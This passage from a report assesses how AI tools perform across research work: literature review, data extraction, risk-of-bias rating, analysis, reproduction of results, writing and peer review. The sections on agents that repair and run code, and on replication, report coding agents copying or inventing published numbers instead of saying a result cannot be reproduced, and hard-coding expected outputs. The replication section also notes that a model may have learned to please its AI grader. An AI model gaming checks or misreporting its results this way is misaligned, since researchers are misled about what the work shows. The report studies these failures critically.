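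In the otto-SR test, the model was 93.1% accurate on 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for people. Adjudicators decided which answers were right without knowing their source. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) offers a more realistic comparison, using six reviews that were already under way. It compared extraction done entirely by people with extraction drafted by Claude and checked by a person. Across 9,341 data items from 63 studies, accuracy was 91.0% with the model and 89.0% without it, and major errors affected 2.5% and 2.7% of items, respectively. The model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

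The versions of Claude in that trial are now long out of date, so the result probably understates what the method can do. Sensitivity was 89.4% with the model and 86.5% without it. CESAR will drop an extraction tool whose sensitivity is below 92%. If the two studies count missed items in the same way, both processes would fail that test, including the one people carried out without the model.

Most of the human time that remains after automation goes into checking. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports that extraction took about 240 minutes per article by hand, 64.5 minutes with a model and a human check, and 4.5 minutes with the model alone. Checking thus took an hour, more than nine-tenths of the combined method's time. It is still needed because, although 98.2% of the 117,889 values the model extracted were right, roughly 2,100 were wrong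 and nothing distinguished them from the rest.

Some forms are harder for AI to fill in. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, reports a mean accuracy of only 73%, and a quarter of the cost figures were wrong.

One way to reduce checking is to run two models and check only the items on which they disagree. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 items from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients, at a total cost of $3.22. Both models were fully right on 82% of the items. The paper's headline figure is that at least one model was right on 95%, but its breakdown adds up to 339 items, or 88%. Both models were wrong on 15 items and gave incomplete answers on another 28. A person who checks only the disagreements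 will miss any item on which both models make the same mistake.

### Judging risk of bias

Reviewers also rate how far they can trust each study. They might ask whether doctors could have guessed which treatment the next patient would get, or whether many patients dropped out. RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk of bias. A model receives the paper and the tool's questions and gives a rating with reasons.

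The published results on risk-of-bias assessment look contradictory. Cao and colleagues report an agreement of 0.98 between otto-SR's RoB 2 ratings and their reference ratings, where 1 is perfect. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) found agreement of only 0.06 to 0.13 for four models from 2025.

Part of the gap arises because Nyrhi and colleagues mainly used Cohen's kappa, while Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2. Both measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, but they estimate it differently. Suppose two raters each call 90 of 100 trials low risk and 10 high risk, but agree on only two of the high-risk ones, so that they agree on 84 trials in total. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 82 trials, which gives a score of (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.11. Gwet's estimate is 18, which gives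 (84 − 18) / (100 − 18), or 0.80. AC2 can also give partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, the same set of ratings by GPT-5-mini scored 0.20 on kappa and 0.88 on AC2.

The choice of statistic does not fully explain the difference, because Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated AC2 for RoB 2 and got only 0.17 to 0.45. The choice of reference ratings matters too. Cao and colleagues had blinded adjudicators review the original ratings first, whereas Nyrhi and colleagues used published ratings unchanged. In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Sahu (2026) criticizes an earlier study of Claude 2 for the latter practice, noting that experienced reviewers using RoB 2 reached a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. When experts agree little more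 than chance would predict, a similarly low kappa between a model and the published ratings does not show that the model is worse than the experts.

Some of the models' faults are apparent regardless of which reference they are compared with. When Nyrhi and colleagues ran the same model twice on the same trials, its two sets of RoB 2 ratings agreed with a kappa of only 0.34 to 0.52. The models also failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. In the environmental health study, GPT-5-mini matched the reference in 64.5% of cases, while the human raters matched it in 87.5% to 91.4%, even though people had already selected the relevant passages for the model. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a larger one might do better.

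### Combining the findings

When studies are similar enough, reviewers combine their results in a weighted average, called a meta-analysis. Ordinary statistical software has done this arithmetic for decades. A language model can write the code for it or describe the results. According to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by one of the companies in Cochrane's trial, RAISE does not accept a meta-analysis calculated by a language model itself, and it asks reviewers to document any code that a model writes.

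Zou and colleagues found reason for caution about having a model write a review. They gave a model the studies included in their two reviews and had it draft each review ten times. A second model scored the drafts against a standard checklist of what a review should report. The results sections earned 68% and 75% of the available points. They contained wrong sample sizes and effect estimates, as well as some invented findings, which the discussion sections then interpreted. The experiment ran on a university's internal platform, so the newest models might make fewer of these errors.

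Small errors can change a conclusion. After otto-SR had updated the 12 Cochrane reviews, two people verified its output before the final meta-analyses. Effects became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Because people also made the final decisions about the data, this part of the project was augmentation, even though the preprint's title refers to automation. The first version, whose abstract Price (2025) reposted under the preprint's title, described a system that worked "from initial search to analysis". The revised version limits the validation to screening, extraction and risk of bias.

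### Narrative reviews and research reports

In a narrative review, the author decides which works to discuss without following fixed rules. Most papers include a short narrative review in their introduction. Research-report tools now produce something similar on request by searching for papers and writing a summary with references.

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing references because they wrote them like any other text, by predicting likely words. An invented reference could combine a real author with a plausible title that nobody had published. Tools that search a database first and cite what they find remove much of the cause. Software can also check whether every reference exists. Claude Science, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a second agent that flags bad citations and numbers it cannot trace to a source.

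*Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) describes a scientist asking Claude Science for a "comprehensive meta-analysis" of work on AI and biosecurity. Claude Science wrote code to search OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and returned spreadsheets of papers, charts and a report on trends in the field. The scientist said the report was "not really a meta-analysis". The test did not measure how many citations were wrong or how many papers were missing, so it cannot show how well the second agent works.

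Even a real reference may not support the sentence it follows. The model in Zou and colleagues' experiment was given the papers and still made up results. Finding such errors requires reading the source, which is slow. To speed this up, Elicit links each extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from. The company reports 96% accuracy in extracting methods, participants and interventions, and a 1.0% rate of made-up values.

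Missed work is harder to measure. In a systematic review, the inclusion criteria define which papers belong, so researchers can calculate sensitivity. A narrative review has no such criteria. An expert may notice that a report leaves out an important paper, but a newcomer, who has the most to gain from the report, probably won't. Such omissions matter little in a quick introduction to a field, but they matter a great deal when someone claims that nobody has studied a question before.

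### Reviews that nobody would do by hand

A review starts to go out of date after its last search. A "living" review avoids this by repeating the search regularly and adding new studies as they appear. Few teams can keep this up for years, since every update means more screening and extraction. Updating 12 reviews in two days, as otto-SR did, would make frequent updates practical for many more topics, even if people then spend several days verifying the changes. Whenever a better model comes out, a team could also rescreen all the old records, which people would almost never do by hand, to find studies that an earlier model missed.

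Other literatures are too large to review even once. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, more than three a day. At the COVID-19 team's pace, extracting data from all of them would take about eight years, and most of the models studied would be obsolete by then. Missing a few studies does little harm to an overview of this kind.

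The same tools also create work for people, who must build test sets, screen samples twice and document what the model did. Many teams seem to skip at least some of this work. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that studies of these tools rarely reported safeguards that a reader could verify.

### Verdicts

Data extraction is the closest to automation of the steps that still need people. Models already match or beat people in several tests, and people spend most of the remaining time checking the results. If current models make fewer major errors than a pair of human extractors, a spot check will be enough for many kinds of data. Screening for medical reviews is further from automation, because a team cannot easily tell in advance which reviews a model will handle badly.

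| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a literature | Automate | Read what looks useful |
| Formal search | Augment | Test the query, run it and record it |
| Screening for a medical review | Augment | Screen alongside the model and settle disagreements |
| Screening for a broad map of a field | Automate | Check a sample |
| Data extraction | Augment | Check values against the papers |
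| Risk of bias | Augment | Make the rating, with the model as a second opinion |
| Combining and interpreting findings | Augment | Decide which studies belong together and verify every number |
| Checking that references exist | Automate | Look at the ones the software flags |
| Checking that references support the text | Augment | Read the cited passages |
| Frequent updates and very large reviews | Add | Verify changes that affect the conclusions |

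## Data analysis and research code

Turning data into a finding takes five steps: cleaning the data, choosing a statistical model or test, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, can attempt all five from a single request. If a political scientist asks Claude Code how education relates to political participation, it will load and clean the data, run regressions, draw charts and save publication-ready tables, as Pepinsky (2026) explains in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*. If the user doesn't specify a regression model, the agent guesses, usually correctly in Pepinsky's view.

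Mistakes in running code are easy to notice. If a software package is missing, the program stops with an error message, and the agent can install it and try again. A bad decision about which records to keep produces no error, and the resulting table looks as tidy as a correct one.

### Code that runs and answers the wrong question

Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover, so the drug has no benefit. But 40 of the drug patients stop taking it because of side effects, and only five of them recover. In the placebo group, five patients stop and none of them recovers. An analyst's program drops everyone with an incomplete treatment record, which sounds like ordinary data cleaning. Among the remaining patients, the recovery rate is 75% (45 out of 60) with the drug and 53% (50 out of 95) with the placebo. The program has no bug, but it compares patients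 who could tolerate the drug with nearly everyone in the placebo group, whereas a doctor wants to know what happens to all the patients who start treatment.

Papers often leave such decisions out. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) names unstated choices about missing values, sample restrictions and variable transformations as causes of failed attempts to reproduce results. Its system runs code written by a model and returns any errors or mismatches with the published results so the model can try again. This works when there is a published result to match. New research has none, so the model gets only error messages, and the drug trial would not have produced any. If a model also labelled the data, the analyst has to correct for its labelling errors too.

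An agent can also overlook part of the data. Philine Guckelberger, a molecular geneticist at Stanford, gave a dataset of 30 million rows to Kosmos, an agent that reads papers and analyses data. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After Guckelberger corrected it, the analysis revealed a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. This is a single anecdote, with no count of how often Kosmos used every column correctly. But both contributed to the finding, since Guckelberger knew that the column mattered and Kosmos found the pattern once it used the column.

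The developer's safeguards would not have helped much here. According to SourceForge's product description, *Edison Analysis*, a typical Kosmos run executes about 42,000 lines of analysis code, and every conclusion in its report links to the lines behind it. Those links let a reader check what Kosmos did with the data, but none would point to a column it never used. Broad requests make omissions more likely because they leave more decisions to the agent. Edison Scientific's *Expanding Kosmos Data Access Capabilities* describes a broad request in which the company gave Kosmos one dataset on gene activity in pancreatic cancer cells and asked it to investigate how such tumours develop, across cells, mice and patients.

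### A randomised comparison of 103 teams

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested how much AI helps researchers check published analyses. Their 2025 paper was titled *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams on assessing research reproducibility*. The figures here come from the final version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), accepted by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. At seven events between February and November 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a paper from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, using the original authors' data and code.

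- **Human-only** teams could not use any AI.
- **AI-assisted** teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- **AI-led** teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They were not supposed to read the paper, the data or the code, and if ChatGPT could not run an analysis itself, they could run only the code it gave them.

The teams first tried to reproduce a few results that the organisers had chosen and already reproduced. They then looked for errors in the code and data. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example by changing the main variable. Finally, they proposed and ran up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds under a reasonable change of method. A check counted as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the paper's strategy, or if it corrected a major error.

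| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes taken by successful teams | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

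The AI-led teams did much worse than the others at reproducing results, and clearly worse on robustness checks. On average, ChatGPT did not augment the work of the AI-assisted teams. They had no measurable advantage over the human-only teams on any outcome, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. With controls for team size, skill and other factors, the gap in major errors is about one per team (p = 0.006).

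In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their teams took 11 minutes longer on average than the human-only teams, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have shifted responsibility to the AI. The choice of software may also matter, because the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found more major errors than any other group, while ChatGPT's built-in interpreter ran Python.

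People did not catch errors reliably either. On average, teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, but even the human-only teams, with seven hours and the original code, missed most of the errors.

All of these results are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now long out of date. The setup of the AI-led condition is dated too. Participants had to pass a chatbot data and error messages that they were not supposed to read themselves, and they described long debugging loops and growing frustration. A current coding agent opens the files and reads the error messages itself.

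### Agents that repair and run code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two AI coding agents the anonymised data and code behind 54 papers, with 221 results to reproduce and no human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the results right, and got every result right for 78.0% of the papers. For Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the gap came from how well the agents repaired the code, which often needed missing software or referred to folders that existed only on the original researchers' computers. Claude Code fixed such problems every time, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the results.

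As in the Brodeur experiment, people had already reproduced nearly all of the chosen results, so neither study shows how agents perform on a typical archive, which may be incomplete. The papers and scoring differ, but the rise from 37% to 78% suggests that the tools have improved a great deal. Codex scored 35.8%, so results also depend heavily on the choice of agent. Both agents have since had newer versions.

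Ten of the results could not be reproduced because essential data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents always did when they had only the available data and code. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the published paper, accuracy on these ten fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the printed number instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. An agent that checks a paper should therefore not see the paper's results until it has produced its own.

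Reproducing a result shows only that the code yields the published number. If the authors merged two datasets wrongly, a perfect reproduction repeats their mistake. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test whether the agents could find such errors, so the improvement since 2024 may not extend to this task, on which ChatGPT did the most harm.

Replicating a result without the original code is harder, because the agent has to make decisions that the paper leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 such tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end AI chip to write the code, run the experiment and redraw the figure. The original experiment often needs more time or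 computing power than this, so the agent must design a smaller one that tests the same claim. Another AI system then grades the work on five points, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent cheated.

The researchers used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs Codex much as a scientist would direct a programmer. On the other 68 tasks, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5. Codex was also running on GPT-5.5 when Faraday directed it, so the extra points must have come from better instructions. Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism that a paper described, while the other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the program.

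The grader was also built on GPT-5.5, and Faraday had trained on its grades, so part of the lead may come from Faraday learning to produce work that this grader scores highly. Falck and colleagues paid 20 experts to rank the agents' work, and the experts also favoured Faraday in cases where the grader had scored it higher. But the grades are averages over the five points and do not show what share of the figures an agent replicated well enough for a scientist to rely on.

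### Who uses agents, and where the time goes

Most quantitative social scientists were not yet using coding agents regularly in early 2026. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 of them in February and March and found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but below 10% in communication, education and public health. Men used agents more than twice as often as women. Anthropic sells one of these agents and recruited respondents by offering access to a study with free accounts, so the sample may over-represent enthusiasts. Usage records better show how much of scientists' AI use goes to analysis, because they do not depend on who answers a survey.

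The survey also covered research output, but it cannot show whether agents raise it, because productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner. According to Blockchain News, agents may help more at the start of a project than with finishing a paper, or the papers may not have had time to appear. Anthropic plans randomised experiments, which could distinguish between these explanations.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* describes a ten-day pilot in which a single researcher used several models and agents to compare questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with new questions written by AI. The models extracted 1,071 multiple-choice maths questions from PDFs, matched them to textbook passages, wrote new questions and graded both sets. The researcher spent about 80 hours on the project, of which about 42 hours (52.5%) went on building and running the pipeline.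 The researcher wrote no questions, but had to set constraints, build checks, recover from tool failures and trace where each piece of data came from.

Much of this counts as added work, because without AI one person could hardly have written and graded a thousand questions in ten days and would probably have designed a smaller study. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the researcher saved time overall.

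The pilot also shows how hard it is to hand data cleaning and interpretation over to AI. Two models filtered out questions with missing figures or tables, and one kept 1,013 while the other kept 1,027. Both then gave the new questions slightly higher average grades than the real SAT questions, but the new questions were statistically equivalent to the originals on only 9 to 12 of the 24 grading criteria, with gaps in difficulty and depth of skill. The same models had written the questions, an AI system had drawn up the criteria, and no student sat the test. The grades are therefore only the models' ratings of the questions, and a researcher who looked only at the averages could mistake them for evidence that the questions measure mathematical ability as well as those written by experts.

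### Hundreds of defensible analyses

An analyst who makes no mistakes can still reach a false conclusion by trying too many analyses. Suppose an economist wants to know whether a training programme raises wages. There are three reasonable ways to measure wages, four sets of control variables, three rules for handling extreme values, four definitions of the sample and two statistical models. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 possible analyses, or specifications, and the economist could defend any of them to a referee.

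Suppose the programme has no effect. A result conventionally counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so on average about 14 of the 288 specifications will be significant. If the specifications were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k attempts would be 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five and 64% for 20. Specifications that share a dataset overlap heavily, so the true chance rises more slowly. If trying all 288 carries the same risk of a false positive as ten independent tests, that risk is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

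A false positive rate of 40% could make most of the findings in a literature false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If each researcher runs one test that detects 80% of true effects and has a 5% false positive rate, they get 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of their findings are false. If each runs all 288 specifications and reports the best, the false positive rate rises to 40% and they get 360 false findings. Even if they also find all 100 true effects, 78% of their findings are false.

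Researchers had this problem long before AI, but the time each analysis took limited it. Someone who needs an afternoon for each specification will probably stop after a few. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, extended a published paper with AI in an hour, according to the Niskanen Center podcast *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* At that speed, one person can try hundreds of specifications in a week without thinking of it as a search.

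The search can also start from an innocent instruction. In an example by Alizadeh and colleagues, a paper reports an effect of 0.18 (p = 0.03), but its code produces 0.12 (p = 0.08). An agent told to try defensible alternatives and pick the one closest to the paper may change the control variables or drop part of the sample until it gets 0.18.

The study's evidence that agents actually do this is weaker than its abstract suggests. Both agents received the paper and an instruction of this kind, but nearly all the results were reproducible, so there was little to search for. The harm appeared in the ten impossible cases, where accuracy was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Claude Code's accuracy had already dropped to 63.3% when it saw the paper without the instruction, so only Codex did worse because of the instruction. Both agents invented or copied numbers, which is a different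 fault from choosing a convenient specification.

The standard remedy is pre-registration. Before seeing the data, researchers deposit a dated plan that names the outcome, the sample, the control variables and the test. They report any other analysis as exploratory. Only the planned test counts as confirmation, which brings the false positive rate back to 5%. Brodeur and colleagues registered their plan after the pilot event, listed their departures from it and marked the exploratory analyses. They still had several planned outcomes, which calls for a further correction. A simple, strict one is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. For the gap in major errors between human-only and AI-assisted teams, multiplying the p-value of 0.006 by the seven outcomes in the main regressions gives 0.042, which is still just below the 0.05 threshold.

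Pre-registration is less convincing when the data already exist. An agent could run all 288 specifications on a public dataset before its user registers the one with the best result. Researchers can guard against this by locking away half of the data, exploring the other half freely, and then running one chosen specification once on the locked half. If the search finds a false positive 40% of the time, and the second test confirms it 5% of the time, the combined false-positive rate is 2%. However, splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each test, which makes real but modest effects easier to miss.

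The other remedy is to report every specification. If 14 of 288 are significant, readers can see that this is about what chance produces on average. In a randomised experiment, the team can also shuffle the records of who received the treatment, rerun all 288 specifications, and repeat this 1,000 times. That shows how often chance alone gives as many significant results as the real data did. The computer time costs little and an agent can write the code for all the combinations, so a check that few researchers used to bother with can become routine. People still have to decide which specifications belong on the list, since 200 bad ones can hide a real effect. Hall has built a tool that lets readers make their own design choices.

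### Verdicts

Running code is ready for automation, at least with the best agents. Writing it is too, if the plan is explicit, because researchers can easily test the program by simulating data with a known effect, such as a 5% wage increase, and checking whether the program recovers it. This test only shows that the code carries out the plan. It would not reveal that the plan itself was bad, for example because it wrongly dropped patients from a drug trial, so data cleaning and the choice of model still need someone who knows how the data were produced.

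The conclusion about finding errors is the least certain. In 2024, people did better without a model. Current models are far stronger, but a researcher who reads the model's list of errors first may stop looking too soon. Researchers can avoid this by searching separately from the model and then comparing lists.

An AI agent can automate most of the work of reproducing a paper's results with the authors' own code, which some journals already pay for. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study in top economics journals. For the many papers that nobody would pay to check, the agent adds a task that would otherwise not be done.

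| Part of the task | Verdict, December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Augment | Explain what the columns mean and decide which records to drop |
| Choosing a model or test | Augment | Make the choice before seeing the results |
| Writing code for an explicit plan | Automate | Test it on data with a known answer |
| Running and repairing code | Automate | Look at failures and a sample of the output |
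| Interpreting the result | Augment | Decide whether the analysis answers the question |
| Reproducing results that journals already check | Automate | Review the mismatches |
| Reproducing results that nobody checked before | Add | Follow up serious failures |
| Finding errors in published code | Augment | Search separately, then compare lists |
| Running every defensible specification | Add | Decide which ones are defensible |

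## Writing and peer review

Writing a paper involves language work (translation, grammar and formatting), drafting text from finished results, and working out an argument, which many researchers do by writing it down. A language model can produce the text for all three in seconds. That completes the task if the author needs only the text, but an author who writes to work out an argument may still need to do that thinking.

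### Language work, drafting and thinking

An author who asks a model to correct grammar or reformat references knows what the text should say and can spot most mistakes in one reading. Translation is riskier because an author who needs it is unlikely to notice if the model changes a claim. For example, a Korean author might write that a drug "may reduce" pain, and the model might translate this as "reduces" pain.

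A model might draft a methods section from the analysis code or an abstract from the tables. Researchers know their own results, so they can check the draft, but they have to compare every number and reference with its source, which many apparently don't do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers posted in August 2025 contained thousands of non-existent references, including 8,140 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 3,353 on the preprint server arXiv. Subfields that used more AI had more of these references (a correlation of 0.44), although the correlation doesn't establish where any particular reference came from. Software can check whether a reference exists, so these errors are easy to prevent.

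Working out an argument is different because the author needs to understand it as well as produce the text. Suppose a researcher tries to explain in writing why a drug helped only older patients, gets stuck, goes back to the data and finds that younger patients received a lower dose. A model given the same tables might have supplied a plausible explanation, and the researcher would have had no reason to look again. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) warns that authors who only proofread a model's prose may reflect less and overlook weak arguments. Participants at a workshop described in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) also worried that people might skip "the thinking step altogether".

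Neither source measures this harm. If it is real, authors, like students, have a reason to write without a model, because they gain understanding by writing. They can still ask a model to criticize the argument after they have drafted it.

### How many papers use AI

Holzwarth and colleagues used 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT's release to estimate the share of papers written with AI. Their data cover 1.19 million biomedical papers. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33% had the 2018 to 2022 trend continued.

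Let q be the observed share of abstracts with the word, p the share expected without AI assistance, r the share among AI-assisted abstracts, and β the share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted. Then q = (1 − β)p + βr, which gives β = (q − p) / (r − p). Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

A single word gives a low estimate of the share of AI-assisted abstracts because many of them do not contain it. With a large enough group of words, nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one, so the minimum estimate is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

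This method finds signs of AI assistance in 89% of the papers from December 2025 and 77% of those from 2025 as a whole. A paper counts even if a model edited only one paragraph. In passages of equal length, 68% of discussion sections showed signs of AI assistance, compared with 32% of methods sections. Authors interpret their results in the discussion, so writing and thinking are hardest to separate there. Word counts cannot show whether a model improved the wording of an argument or supplied the argument itself.

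The share for 2025 was 37% in countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% elsewhere. All these figures are based on the assumption that the older word trends would have continued without AI. People may have picked up words that a model uses often from reading, or learned to avoid them.

### More papers, and a lost signal of quality

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how authors' output changed after they started using AI. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To detect AI assistance, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words matched the pattern in the rewritten versions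 closely enough.

The researchers dated each author's adoption of AI from their first such manuscript. They then compared adopters' output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They excluded papers on AI itself, a field that was growing quickly anyway. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

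The rise was largest for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names and institutions are a crude guide to someone's first language, but one would expect this pattern if AI mainly reduces the effort of writing in a foreign language.

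The study does not establish that AI caused the rise. Authors chose whether to use AI, and those with ambitious plans may have adopted it sooner. Apparent adoption will also tend to coincide with productive periods, because an author who posts three manuscripts in a month gives the detector three chances to find AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also tested whether complex writing, meaning long sentences and long words, still indicates good research. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading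 machine-learning conference.

Sophisticated prose used to take skill and effort, so it was weak evidence of a careful team. Now anyone can produce it, which explains why the link with quality would disappear, but not why it would reverse. Perhaps the authors who leave most of a model's style in place also check their research least. The result does not show that AI assistance makes a given paper worse, but editors can no longer use prose as a quick sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on famous names and institutions, which would hurt many of the authors whose output rose most.

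AI may also have led authors to read more widely. Those who adopted it were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less well known.

### Why detectors cannot judge a single paper

A method that can estimate how common AI assistance is across a million papers may not be able to tell whether a particular paper used it. Suppose 25% of abstracts were AI-assisted and all of those contained the word "these", as did a third of the other abstracts. Half of the abstracts with that word would then come from people writing alone. Commercial detectors use much more evidence than one word, but when few people break the rules, a large share of the papers they flag can still be false positives.

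*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) illustrates this with a conference that receives 20,000 submissions and has a detector that catches 80% of violations.

| Submissions that break the rule | Compliant submissions wrongly flagged | Violations caught | Compliant authors accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 |

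In the last row, six out of seven accusations are false. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add that these errors disproportionately affect non-native English speakers.

Real detectors also miss a lot of AI use. The detector in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed using AI, although some of those authors may have used it very little.

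Most journals allow AI for some purposes, so even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether a referee had broken their rules. It would flag a referee who wrote a report and had a model correct the English, although the rules usually allow this. It would also miss a referee who broke the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot but wrote every word of the report personally.

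### Disclosure

Most journals therefore rely on authors to disclose how they used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and the rest had no identifiable policy. AI use grew equally fast at journals with and without policies. This is unsurprising because nearly all the policies permit AI, and the researchers did not know when each policy took effect.

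The rules have not produced much disclosure either. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI-assisted writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, when He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it. They searched only the methods and acknowledgements, so they missed statements elsewhere, such as in cover letters. Authors may not know the rules, or may fear that referees will doubt their originality.

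Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. ICLR required authors to declare any use, both in the paper and on the submission form.

Disclosure statements mostly concern polishing text and editing code. The 109 researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed cared more about AI that generates data, develops theories or proposes hypotheses. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure compulsory for some tasks and optional for others. Glynn, a critic whom Bradford quotes in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, objects to exemptions for "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. The boundary is vague, but when nine in ten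 papers show signs of AI, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that a model improved the wording, whereas they know where to look for mistakes if they read that it chose the statistical test.

### A randomised trial of feedback to reviewers

When authors write more papers, reviewers have more work. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Tired reviewers often write comments such as "not novel", which authors cannot act on.

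Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025. They randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it against the paper for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, and suggested changes. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them. The system cost about 50 cents per review.

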